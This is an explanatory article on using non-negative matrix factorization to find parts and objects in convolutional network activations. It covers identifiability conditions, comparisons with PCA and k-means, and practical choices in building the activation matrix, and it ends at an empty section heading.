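# Non-negative matrix factorization of convolutional network activations for finding parts and objects

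## Feature maps, factors and the origins of the method

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Researchers apply it to convolutional networks, a family of neural networks for image recognition, to find out what a trained network detects in a picture. They factorize the numbers that one layer computes for an image or a set of images, which gives a few recurring patterns and a map of where each one occurs. Many of the maps cover things a person can name. For a set of elephant photographs, one map may cover mostly the heads and another the legs, even though nobody labeled either.

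### What a convolutional layer outputs

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer holds a set of learned detectors, and each detector is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 cells wide and as deep as the data it reads. The network slides the grid across its input. At every stop it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products, so a close match between input and weights gives a large sum. A detector of this kind is a channel. Since it runs at every stop, its results keep the layout of the picture. The results of all the channels in one layer form a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth equal to the number of channels. This block is the feature map, and a single number in it is an activation. (Usage varies: many papers say "filter" for channel, and "neuron" for either a channel or one cell of the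 block.)

Rectification, or ReLU, then applies the function max(x, 0) to each sum. This sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so none of the resulting activations are negative. Some layers are also followed by pooling, which shrinks the grid. Max-pooling, the common form, keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 square, halving the grid's height and width.

VGG-19 is a convenient running example. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built it from sixteen convolutional layers followed by three layers that classify the image. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The convolutional layers preserve height and width, so only pooling shrinks the grid. Four pooling layers before the last convolutional block reduce each side from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and then 14, while the number of channels grows from 64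 to 512. The last convolutional layer, conv5_4, therefore outputs 14 × 14 × 512 numbers, or 100,352 activations per image. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, used this layer for their first experiments.

Each of the 196 cells in the 14 by 14 grid has one value in each of the 512 channels. Together, these values form a vector that describes the part of the image around that cell. Collins and colleagues point out that the input image has the same form, with three numbers at each pixel that describe its colour in terms of red, green and blue. Deep in the network, the vectors are longer and describe more abstract properties. A cell together with its vector is called a position.

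Each position in a feature map is usually said to correspond to a patch of the image, which is accurate enough for reading the map. Neighbouring positions in conv5_4 are 16 pixels apart. However, the patch has no sharp edge. Simonyan and Zisserman note that two stacked 3 by 3 layers draw on a 5 by 5 window of their input, and three draw on a 7 by 7 window. The same calculation through all the layers and poolings of VGG-19 up to conv5_4 gives a window of 252 pixels, which is wider than the image. Pixels near the middle of the window usually have the most influence, but the vector at a position on an elephant's ear can depend partly on the trunk or the grass.

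### Why one channel is seldom enough

Looking at the 512 channels one at a time sometimes shows what each detects, but a channel may respond to several things, or be one of several that respond to the same thing. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes both cases in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. Several channels seemed to detect floppy ears, with slight differences in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounded them. Other neurons, which the paper calls "poly-semantic", respond to a mixture of things such as cats and cars.

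In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how common this is in AlexNet, an older and smaller network. They used a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and materials to parts and whole objects. For 682 of the concepts, the labels included outlines. Fong and Vedaldi first looked for the single channel that best matched each concept's outlines, counting a channel as "on" wherever its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values across the whole collection. They scored the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area where two regions overlap divided by the area they cover together. Then they trained a weighted sum of all the channels in the layer to match the same outlines.

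In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted sum outlined 75.7% of the concepts at least as well as the best single channel did. For detecting only whether an image contained the concept, the figure was 88.1%. Average outlining performance peaked at about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These counts are rough because scores for parts and materials fell again as more channels were added, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training. Many channels also responded to more than one concept. One channel in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of the channels in the first layer were each the best single-channel detector for 20 or more concepts.

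A layer has far fewer channels than there are things in the world for a network to tell apart, so it must represent at least some of them with combinations of channels. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives much the same explanation using the term superposition, which means packing more concepts into a layer than it has neurons, and it still lists neurons with several unrelated meanings as a common finding.

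In Fong and Vedaldi's experiments, the best single channel traced outlines better than the weighted sum for about a quarter of the concepts, mostly those with few training images or objects covering less than 1% of the picture. The results are still good evidence that mixtures of channels represent parts and objects. However, the method allows negative weights and needs a labelled set of images for every concept, so the results don't show that an algorithm could find those mixtures without labels.

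One way to handle a channel with several meanings is to split it into several channels with one meaning each, as *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) does. Factorization instead leaves the channels unchanged and searches for better units among combinations of them.

### Writing the feature map as a product

Take the 196 positions of the VGG-19 feature map and write their vectors under one another. This gives the activation matrix A, with 196 rows (positions) and 512 columns (channels). Matrix factorization looks for two smaller matrices, H and W, such that

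A ≈ HW.

H has 196 rows and k columns, and W has k rows and 512 columns. The user chooses k, the rank, and usually keeps it small. For a single position i the equation reads

Aᵢ ≈ Hᵢ₁W₁ + Hᵢ₂W₂ + … + HᵢₖWₖ,

where Aᵢ is the vector at that position and W₁ to Wₖ are the rows of W. In other words, the same k patterns make up every position, in different amounts.

A row of W holds 512 numbers, one per channel, and represents a mix of channels, or a direction in channel space. A column of H holds 196 coefficients, which give the strength of one pattern at every position. Reshaping the column into a 14 by 14 grid and enlarging it to the size of the image produces a heat map. A row of W and the matching column of H together form a factor. The product HW is the reconstruction, and NMF adjusts H and W to minimize the sum of the squared differences between A and HW while keeping every entry of H and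 W non-negative.

A small example shows how the factorization handles a channel shared by two patterns. Suppose a layer has four channels and the factorization has found two directions, W₁ = (2, 1, 0, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3). A position with activations (4, 3, 0, 3) is then exactly 2W₁ + W₂, and a position with activations (0, 2, 0, 6) is 2W₂. The first two channels are active together in W₁, so a single coefficient covers both. The second channel also belongs to W₂, so on its own it would seem to respond to two unrelated things. The factorization splits that channel's activation of 3 at the first position into 2 from W₁ and 1 from W₂.

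NMF only approximates real activations. With k = 3, the matrices H and W for one VGG-19 image hold 588 and 1,536 numbers, together about 2% of the 100,352 they approximate, so some information is lost. For a set of images, the user stacks the rows of all of them into one tall matrix. H grows by 196 rows per image while W stays the same size, so all the images share one set of directions and each gets its own heat maps.

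In most of this literature, a concept is a factor that a person could recognize and name. Some authors use the word more widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, counts any coherent, reusable unit of information as a concept, even if people have no description for it. The algorithm only reduces a squared error, which doesn't require the factors to be recognizable, so whether people can recognize and name them has to be tested.

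### From faces to network activations

Factorization with a non-negativity constraint dates back at least to Paatero and Tapper (1994), but Lee and Seung (1999) made it famous. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* factorized the raw pixel values of 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, into 49 basis images. These showed mouths, noses and other parts of a face, in several versions and positions, and NMF reconstructed each photograph by adding some of them together. Lee and Seung attributed this parts-based result to the constraint, which rules out subtraction. On the same data, vector quantization, which assigns each face to a single prototype, produced 49 whole faces. Principal component analysis, which allows negative values, produced "eigenfaces", many of which had no obvious meaning.

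They also factorized word counts from encyclopedia articles, with 200 factors. The word "lead" appeared in two of them, with "copper" and "steel" in one and "rules" and "law" in the other. The factors thus separated two meanings of the word, as they do for a channel with two meanings in the toy case.

Lee and Seung warned that the method that had worked on faces might fail on objects seen from very different viewpoints or objects with many moving joints, and that such cases would probably need models with several layers. Pixels make such cases difficult because each one represents a fixed place in the frame, so a mouth that moves a little becomes a different pattern. A convolutional network applies each channel at every position, so a channel that responds to mouths does so wherever the mouth is, and the rows of A can come from any position in any picture. The network's layers have already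 done much of the matching of one mouth to another, so the factorization only has to sort the results.

Two groups apparently moved from factorizing pixels to factorizing activations in 2018. In March, Olah and colleagues factorized the activations of single images to condense thousands of neurons into a few groups that a user could understand quickly. They computed new groups for each image and thought that groups from one image would not work well on another. In June, Collins and colleagues stacked the activations of whole sets of images so that a factor could mark the same part in all of them, and called this deep feature factorization. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), a paper for the 2021 AAAI conference, replaced A in the network with the reconstruction HW and checked how much the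 output changed. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), presented at the CVPR conference in 2023, factorized the activations of image crops, using one averaged vector per crop instead of one vector per position.

These papers cite one another less than their dates suggest. Collins and colleagues cite Lee and Seung but not Olah and colleagues, and wrote that to the best of their knowledge nobody had yet proposed applying NMF to the activations of a trained network. They had most likely not seen the paper by Olah and colleagues, as the two were published three months apart. Zhang and colleagues cite Olah and colleagues but not Collins and colleagues. Fel and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues but neither of the 2018 factorization papers. Surveys can also miss the early work. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) dates the first unsupervised search for concepts spread over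 several channels to ACE, a 2019 clustering method. It therefore helps to search the literature under several names for what is mathematically one operation, including "neuron groups", "deep feature factorization" and "non-negative concept activation vectors".

The papers also use different letters. From here on, A, H, W and k have the meanings Collins and colleagues give them. In the paper by Zhang and colleagues, however, W stands for the weights of the classifier and U for the part of the data that the factors fail to reproduce, whereas in CRAFT U holds the coefficients. Lee and Seung put each image in a column instead of a row, so all their matrices have rows and columns swapped, which the table marks with a raised T.

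| Work | Data, A | Coefficients, H | Directions, W | Rank, k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Seung | Vᵀ | Hᵀ | Wᵀ | r |
| Collins and colleagues | A | H | W | k |
| Zhang and colleagues | V | S | P | c′ |
| Fel and colleagues | A | U | Wᵀ | r |

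## Why non-negative factors suit rectified activations

Lee and Seung attributed the noses and mouths in their basis images to the non-negativity constraint, which lets parts be added but not subtracted. The same constraint can be applied to a rectified layer because every entry of A is at least zero, so Collins and colleagues considered NMF "naturally applicable" to such layers. Layers that output negative numbers need a variant such as semi-NMF. Non-negative activations make NMF possible, but the reason to prefer it to other factorizations is how the constraint shapes the factors.

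### Adding without cancelling

The activations at each position are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per channel. The points with no negative coordinates form the non-negative orthant, which with two channels is the upper right quarter of the plane. All the rows of A lie in this orthant, and NMF requires the rows of W to lie there too.

Now suppose that HW reproduces A exactly and that channel 3 is silent at position i. The equation for that single entry is

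0 = Hᵢ₁W₁₃ + Hᵢ₂W₂₃ + … + HᵢₖWₖ₃.

Because none of the terms is negative, they can sum to zero only if each one is zero. Every factor present at position i therefore has a weight of zero on channel 3. If negative values were allowed, one factor could include channel 3 and another could subtract it. With real data the factorization is only approximate, so the weight may be small instead of zero, but any activation that a factor adds to an inactive channel is still an error that no other factor can remove.

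This makes the factors more likely to represent parts. A single factor for a whole elephant would add the leg channels at positions on the head, where they are mostly inactive. Using separate factors for the head and legs avoids that error. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, gives a second reason why the solutions contain many zeros. At the best solution, each entry of H and W is either zero or at a value where a slight change no longer reduces the error. For some entries, a negative value would reduce the error further, but the constraint keeps them at zero.

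A zero in H means that a factor contributes nothing at that position. A zero in A shows that the channel is off but not how far its sum was below the threshold, because rectification turns both −0.1 and −50 into zero.

In NMF, the non-negative combinations of two directions fill a wedge that starts at the origin, and with more directions the wedge becomes a many-sided cone. An exact factorization is a cone with k edges that contains all the data and lies inside the non-negative orthant. Only the direction of each edge matters. Doubling all the activations at a position moves its point further out along the same ray, so a faint ear and a distinct ear can share one factor.

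### PCA and k-means under the same objective

The two usual alternatives are principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and k-means, which assigns each data point to the nearest of k prototypes. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) write all three methods as minimizing the squared difference between A and HW. The methods differ only in which matrices H and W they allow.

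| Method | Constraint | What a position can be |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of H has a single 1 and is otherwise zero | One pattern at a fixed strength |
| PCA | The rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another | A sum of patterns with plus or minus signs |
| NMF | No entry of H or W is negative | A sum of patterns in non-negative amounts |

A small example shows the differences. Let a layer have three channels and let two parts occur in the pictures, an ear with direction W₁ = (2, 1, 0) and a trunk with direction W₂ = (0, 1, 3). The second channel responds to both. Four positions have these activations:

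| Activations | Coefficients | Content |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | ear |
| (4, 2, 0) | (2, 0) | ear, twice as strong |
| (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1) | trunk |
| (2, 2, 3) | (1, 1) | ear and trunk |

With two clusters, k-means groups the first two positions and the last two. Its prototypes are the cluster averages, (3, 1.5, 0) and (1, 1.5, 3). The first points in the ear's direction, but it reconstructs the faint and the strong ear identically. The second is a trunk with some ear mixed in, because the position that contains both parts can belong to only one cluster.

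PCA usually begins by subtracting the average of the data, here (2, 1.5, 1.5). The first component is then about (0.68, 0.10, −0.72), which is positive for ears and negative for trunks, so it describes a contrast between the two parts rather than either part. The average plus this one component reconstructs (4, 2, 0) as roughly (3.71, 1.75, −0.31), but a rectified layer cannot output a negative value.

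Some versions of PCA, including the one in the paper by Collins and colleagues, skip the subtraction but have the same difficulty from the second component on. *Nested Nonnegative Cone Analysis* (Zhang, Lu and Marron, 2013) explains why. On non-negative data, the first component generally points into the interior of the non-negative orthant, so all its entries are positive. Every later component is orthogonal to the first, so its dot product with the first must be zero, which is possible only if it has both positive and negative entries.

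PCA reconstructs the activations at least as well as NMF does with the same number of factors, since NMF chooses from a smaller set of matrices. But Collins and colleagues object that positive and negative entries cancel in PCA, which makes a single component hard to interpret. Fel and colleagues add that PCA can miss something that hardly varies. If every picture in a set shows a dog's head, the head may contribute little to the variance, even though it matters for recognizing the dog.

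Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison with a drawing in their paper on invertible concept-based explanations. Each dot is an instance, with the strength of a "mouth" concept on the horizontal axis and of "eyes" on the vertical one. PCA starts from the middle of the dots, and one of its directions runs towards negative values. The k-means centres lie in sensible directions, but two clusters may represent a weak and a strong version of the same thing, and isolated dots can produce a meaningless cluster. NMF finds the two directions from the origin with fewer factors. The drawing is a good summary of the argument, but it isn't evidence for it, because the axes are already the right concepts and Zhang and colleagues assume in the caption that only positive values reflect concepts.

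NMF becomes a form of clustering if the columns of the coefficient matrix H are required to be orthogonal. Because the columns are non-negative, two of them are orthogonal only if at every position at least one of them has a zero entry, so each position has at most one factor. *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering* (2012) shows that the result is not ordinary k-means but a weighted form of spherical k-means, which groups points by direction and lets their strength vary. Fel and colleagues describe NMF as a relaxed form of k-means, but they say that requiring the directions to be orthogonal would bring k-means back. That requirement would force the factors to use separate channels, and one position could still contain several factors.

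The claim that NMF factors are easier to interpret was at first based on researchers' impressions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that the non-negativity constraint makes the groups less efficient at representing activations, and says only that in its authors' "experience" they "seem more independent and semantically meaningful". Zhang and colleagues later ran the first experiments with people.

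### When the parts are the only answer

Interpretation also requires that the data settle what the factors are. Without constraints they never do. As Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, point out, one can take any invertible k by k matrix Q and write

HW = (HQ)(Q⁻¹W),

which gives new coefficients and new directions with exactly the same product. Non-negativity excludes every Q that produces a negative entry. It always leaves two harmless changes, reordering the factors and rescaling them (doubling a direction while halving its coefficients). If nothing else is left, the factorization is unique, or identifiable.

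The ear and trunk example is unique in this sense. All four positions lie in the plane through W₁, W₂ and the origin, so any exact factorization with two factors must take its directions from that plane. A vector in the plane has the form

aW₁ + bW₂ = (2a, a + b, 3b).

Its first and third entries are non-negative only if a and b are, so every permitted direction lies in the wedge between W₁ and W₂. The new directions must also form a wedge that contains all the data, including the positions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), which lie on the edges of the old wedge. Only the old wedge meets both conditions, so the new directions must be multiples of W₁ and W₂.

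Now keep the two parts but change the pictures, so that the data consist of only two positions:

(4, 3, 3) = 2W₁ + W₂ and (2, 3, 6) = W₁ + 2W₂.

Ear and trunk occur together at both. The original directions still reproduce the data exactly, but so do the two data rows themselves, used as directions with coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair (6, 4, 3) and (2, 4, 9) also works, as do infinitely many others. A pair works if the wedge between its directions contains the two points and stays inside the orthant. The squared error is zero for all these pairs, so it can't be used to choose between them.

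Judging a factorization by how tidy its heat maps look can favor the wrong one. If the data rows are used as directions, each factor mixes ear and trunk but occurs at only one position, so the heat maps show two separate regions, whereas with the correct directions both heat maps cover both positions.

For NMF to separate two parts, then, the parts must sometimes appear apart. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove a general version of this. Suppose the trunk occurs only where the ear also occurs. Write H₁ and H₂ for the columns of coefficients of the ear and the trunk. For any small positive number ε,

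H₁W₁ + H₂W₂ = (H₁ − εH₂)W₁ + H₂(W₂ + εW₁).

No entry on the right is negative, because H₁ is positive wherever H₂ is. The trunk's direction now includes a little of the ear's, and the ear's heat map is fainter to compensate. The same thing can happen if every channel in one direction also belongs to another. With two factors, the factorization is unique exactly when each factor has a position and a channel that the other lacks.

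With three factors, a factorization can pass the test without being unique. Gillis gives an example that amounts to four positions with activations (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The first three can serve as directions, and adding half of each gives the fourth. Three directions with a single channel each also reproduce the data exactly. Both solutions pass because no factor's positions or channels include all those of another, but only the first solution groups channels together.

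Fu and colleagues give an example of such mixing, in which two methods extracted five topics from 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known guarantee of uniqueness, scattered words about the 1998 White House scandal across several topics. A method designed to have such a guarantee put the scandal, a strike at General Motors and a space shuttle flight into separate topics.

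### Conditions for any number of factors

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, were early in asking when the answer is both unique and correct. They considered pictures of a figure whose parts can each take several positions, and proved that NMF recovers the parts if three things hold:

1. Every picture is a non-negative sum of parts.
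2. Every part, in each of its positions, has a pixel that is on only when that part is there.
3. The pictures include every combination of the parts' positions.

To test this, they drew a stick figure with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions, which makes 256 pictures. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 combinations of limb and position. The torso does not meet the conditions because it appears in every picture, and faint copies of it turned up in several of the limb factors. The formula with ε shows how this can happen. A limb never occurs without the torso, so its direction can include some of the torso without making the reconstruction worse.

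Later work replaced these rules with conditions that don't refer to pictures. The best known is separability, which comes from hyperspectral imaging, a technique that records light from the ground at many wavelengths. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) states the original version, which requires that for each material in the scene, some pixel contains only that material. For a feature map, this means that each factor is the only one active at some position. If each factor is also the only one active in some channel, an exact factorization is unique. Gillis and Rajkó call this double requirement rather strong and say that most data sets don't meet it.

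A weaker condition is enough. Take three factors and draw each position as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for the factors. A position with one factor sits at a corner, and an equal mixture of two sits in the middle of a side. Separability requires a point at every corner. The "sufficiently scattered" condition requires only that the outline around all the points encloses the circle that touches each side at its midpoint, along with a technical requirement that rules out borderline cases. No position has to be pure, but for each factor there must be positions where it is absent while the other two occur in suitable proportions. For k factors, the circle becomes the cone of all non-negative vectors x with

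x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) · ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives the theorem: if the coefficients and the directions are both sufficiently scattered, and k equals the rank of A, the exact factorization is unique. Unfortunately, checking the condition is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

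### Whether feature maps meet the conditions

Feature maps have one clear advantage over pictures of faces. Each row of A describes a position rather than a whole image, so two parts that occur in every photograph can still occur in different rows. An elephant's ears and feet, for example, are usually far enough apart to do so. Neighbouring parts are harder to separate because the activations at each position also depend on a wide area around it, so the head may always affect those at a position on the trunk.

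Any feature present throughout the object can create the same ambiguity as the torso. If some channels respond to grey, wrinkled skin all over an elephant, the factorization may give skin its own factor or distribute it among the factors for the head, legs and back. The reconstruction error alone may not determine which solution results.

The requirement that each factor have its own channel applies only to the images in the factorization, so it can be met even though many channels respond to several concepts, as Fong and Vedaldi found. For example, a channel that responds to both cats and cars is exclusive to cats in a set without cars. A narrow set of images therefore makes the requirement easier to meet, but it can also make parts harder to separate, because the parts of a single kind of object tend to occur together.

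Averaging also affects how tightly the data constrain the factors. Donoho and Stodden show that if every number in the data is above some positive value, many cones fit around the data. The points then lie away from the walls of the orthant, which leaves room to tilt the edges of the cone. Their demonstration uses as many directions as there are axes, but the conclusion is the same with two factors. CRAFT factorizes averages over image crops, and a channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero at every position in the crop. Averages therefore have fewer zeros to constrain the factors than activations at single positions do.

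The theorems also assume an exact factorization with k equal to the rank of A. In practice, factorizations are approximate, and users often choose only a handful of factors for a matrix with hundreds of channels. An approximate factorization may have a single best solution even when the theorems don't guarantee one, or several nearly equal solutions even when an idealized version of the data would have only one. Gillis also notes that finding the best factorization is NP-hard in general, and that most algorithms only guarantee a solution that small changes can't improve.

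The easiest precaution is to choose images in which the parts vary independently, including some where a part is hidden or missing. A user can also check H for any factor that never occurs without another, since it may have absorbed some of the other factor. Gillis and Rajkó prove conditions under which one factor is unique even though others are not.

Another remedy is to add a preference to the objective, such as sparse factors or the narrowest cone that encloses the data. This often leaves a single solution, but it can be the wrong one if the preference doesn't suit the data. For the two positions where ear and trunk occur together, the narrowest cone has the data rows as its edges, which is the wrong solution. Preferring coefficients with many zeros leads to the same solution, while preferring directions with many zeros would recover the ear and the trunk.

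The conditions for PCA and independent component analysis are different but no easier to satisfy. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) proved in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* that PCA recovers the true concepts if these are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie at right angles in the network's space. Independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, doesn't require right angles, but it needs full independence and at most one normally distributed concept. Real concepts often don't meet these conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a network misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, and most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures inspected had dark backgrounds. NMF can tolerate a correlation like that if some positions have darkness without a lantern and others have a lantern without darkness.

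### Absence as evidence

The argument so far assumes that activations are sums of parts, but the non-negativity of A doesn't show that they are. NMF can factorize any non-negative table, including one of rainfall or grocery purchases. Convolutional networks use negative weights throughout, so a channel can respond to one thing only when another is absent.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study such cases. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and some other input that keeps its activation up when the concept is missing. They report that these neurons are common, and that absences matter most for telling similar classes apart. For example, a network can recognize an Irish setter partly by the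 lack of Sussex spaniel features.

In a toy example of this effect, channel 1 detects fur, channel 2 detects a long snout, and channel 3 computes max(fur − snout, 0). Fur alone gives (1, 0, 1), a snout alone gives (0, 1, 0), and both together give (1, 1, 0) instead of their sum, (1, 1, 1). Because channel 3 is zero when both are present, an exact non-negative factorization must give the factor (1, 0, 1) zero weight there, even though there is fur. Two factors are therefore not enough. One exact solution uses three, with separate factors for fur, for the snout and for channel 3 alone. The third factor's heat map would mark furry regions without a snout, and a person would probably name it after something visible in those regions.

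Hesse and colleagues make the same point about explanation methods in general. Most concept discovery methods look for strong activations, and rectification removes the difference between a suppressed channel and one that had nothing to respond to. The researchers also built a small network by hand, modelled on fruit fly motion detectors, whose output subtracts leftward from rightward motion. The image patches with the lowest activation revealed that leftward motion suppresses the output, while those with the highest activation did not.

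This limits what NMF can explain more than it undermines the use of NMF. Additive factors can correctly describe which features are present in one layer, even if a later layer gives some of those factors negative weights. However, NMF cannot represent a concept that is nowhere in the data. If a user factorizes only pictures of Irish setters, no factor can represent the spaniel features whose absence counted, so the set would also need to include pictures of spaniels.

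### Concepts as cones

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) return to the idea of a cone around the data and use it to compare quite different methods. They define the concept cone of a set of directions as all their non-negative combinations. For NMF, this is the cone spanned by the rows of W. They apply the idea mainly to sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions but use only a few for each input, and to concept bottleneck models, which learn directions for concepts that people have labelled. They count a concept from one method as recoverable by another if its direction lies inside the other method's cone.

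In the example with two mixed positions, this test separates the solutions that the squared error could not. The ear, (2, 1, 0), lies outside the cone of the data rows, because writing it as a combination of (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6) takes ⅔ of the first and minus ⅓ of the second. Both data rows lie inside the cone of ear and trunk. But the test needs a reference, and in this example the reference is the answer itself. Rocchi and colleagues use labelled concepts as the reference, which they describe as a partial check rather than the truth, since people choose the labels and may leave out things the network has learned.

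Lying inside a cone is also a weak requirement on its own. Single-channel directions span the whole non-negative orthant, so every non-negative concept lies inside their cone, even though choosing them involves no discovery. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measure how few directions are needed to rebuild a concept and how closely individual directions match it, and they consider no single measure sufficient.

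Their unification goes slightly too far in treating the coefficients of every listed method as non-negative, because the list includes an orthogonality constraint of the kind PCA uses. PCA coefficients take both signs, so PCA spans a flat subspace that extends beyond the non-negative orthant and contains the exact opposite of every direction in it. NMF's non-negative coefficients give a cone, which can exclude opposite directions, so an NMF factor can represent the presence of something without its negative also having to mean something.

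## Building the activation matrix and running the factorization

To run a factorization, the user has to choose the pictures, the rows of A, the algorithm and its starting values. Each of these choices can change the factors.

### Choosing the images

The factorization works on a single image, but the factors then describe only what recurs within it. A small set of images with a common subject can also be enough. Collins and colleagues found recognizable parts of the Taj Mahal using only five photographs.

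To study how a network recognizes a class, the user needs a larger set of images from that class, chosen either by label or by the network's predictions. Fel and colleagues used predictions. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT collects the pictures that the network classifies as chain saws, whatever their labels, because the aim is to understand the network and not the people who labelled the data. In one example, a network mistook an astronaut on the Moon for a shovel. CRAFT traced the error to two concepts common in shovel photographs, dirt and the ski pants people wear to clear snow. A shovel set chosen by label would not include the astronaut, and a set of correctly classified pictures would exclude all such errors.

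Choosing pictures by the network's prediction has a drawback too, because it leaves out the shovels that the network failed to recognize. The best set also depends on the purpose. For one test, *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) used only correctly classified pictures, so that any wrong answer after the factorization would be due to the factorization.

Larger pictures and pictures with stronger activations have more influence on the factorization. Collins and colleagues note that the pictures in a set may differ in size, but a picture of 448 × 448 pixels has 784 positions in the last layer of VGG-19, so it contributes four times as many rows as one of the usual 224 × 224. If all the activations in a picture double, the same relative mismatch produces four times the squared error. Resizing the pictures to a common size removes the first imbalance. Dividing each row by its length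 would remove the second, but it would also amplify faint activations in empty parts of the background.

### Every position or averaged crops

Collins and colleagues use every position of every picture as a row of A. CRAFT instead takes random crops from the pictures, enlarges each crop to the network's input size and runs the network on it. It then averages each channel over all positions, so each crop becomes a single row. The table gives the size of A for the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, with ten crops per picture as an example.

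| Images and rows | Size of A | Numbers in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 image, every position | 196 × 512 | 100,352 |
| 6,000 images, every position | 1,176,000 × 512 | 602 million |
| 6,000 images, ten averaged crops each | 60,000 × 512 | 31 million |

At four bytes per number, the largest of these matrices takes up 2.4 gigabytes. The crops need about a twentieth of the memory, but the network has to run 60,000 times instead of 6,000.

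Many programs store feature maps with the channels before the grid, as n × 512 × 14 × 14, so the user must move the channels to the end before flattening the array into a matrix. Otherwise, the program still produces a matrix of the right shape and reports no error, but each row contains a few channels at many positions instead of all the channels at one position.

Fel and colleagues followed ACE, the earlier clustering method, in using parts of images. ACE cuts out irregular segments and fills the space around them with a uniform value, which can produce activations unrelated to the segment. Rectangular crops avoid the filling, and many networks are trained on such crops. But enlarging a crop changes the scale. A trunk that covers a small part of a photograph may fill most of a crop, and the network may respond to it differently.

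The averaging also discards information. If HW reproduces every row of A, then averaging the rows on both sides gives

average row of A = (average row of H) × W,

so directions that describe the positions also describe the averages. The reverse isn't true. Suppose that half the positions in every crop show an ear, (2, 1, 0), and the other half a trunk, (0, 1, 3). Every crop then has the same average, (1, 1, 1.5), and no factorization of the averages can separate ear from trunk. Smaller crops reduce the problem, because more of them contain only one of the two.

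*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for using every position. It says that pooling assumes a concept is spread evenly over the image, whereas keeping positions separate preserves small parts and multiplies the sample size by the number of positions. The point about parts is sound, but the gain in sample size is smaller than the row count suggests, because the windows of neighbouring positions overlap almost completely, so their activations are far from independent.

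### Grass at the top and grass at the bottom

Zhang and colleagues factorized single positions. Fel and colleagues object that this leads to localized concepts, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. They make the objection in a review of earlier work, without an experiment to support it.

The factorization cannot cause such a split by itself, because location can affect the result only through the activations. A row of A doesn't record which position it came from, and Collins and colleagues point out that shuffling the rows doesn't affect the result. If two patches of grass produce the same activations, their rows are identical and have the same best coefficients.

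Activations often depend to some extent on position in the image. VGG-19 pads its feature maps with zeros before each convolution, and channels can respond to this border. In the last convolutional layer, each position's receptive field is wider than the whole image, so it always includes some of the border, and more on one side than the other unless the position is near the middle. An object's surroundings also tend to vary with its position. Grass at the top of a photograph is usually far away, with a fine texture and perhaps a line of trees above it, while grass at the bottom is close and may have an animal's feet in it.

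Such differences can split a concept, depending on their size and the number of factors. If one channel responds to grass and another to the upper border, grass at the bottom might give (2, 0) and grass at the top (2, 1). A single factor for both rows leaves a squared error of about 0.47, out of a total sum of squares of 9. NMF would probably use a small number of factors on larger differences elsewhere in the pictures. It could separate the top grass from the bottom grass if it had more factors or if the response to the border were stronger.

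Collins and colleagues saw something similar with a set of motorbike pictures. Two of the three factors seemed to mark wheels, and the heat maps showed that one covered the tops of the wheels and the other the bottoms. The split followed the position within the wheel, not within the picture, so context is a likelier cause than the border.

The problem raised in the objection can therefore occur, but it comes from the network, not the choice of rows. Averaging over a crop removes most of the information about position within the crop, but distant grass still looks different from near grass, so crops from the top and bottom of a picture may still end up in different factors. A user who suspects a split can cut the same photographs at different heights, so that each patch of grass moves up or down in the frame, and check whether the same factor still marks it.

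### Finding the coefficients and directions

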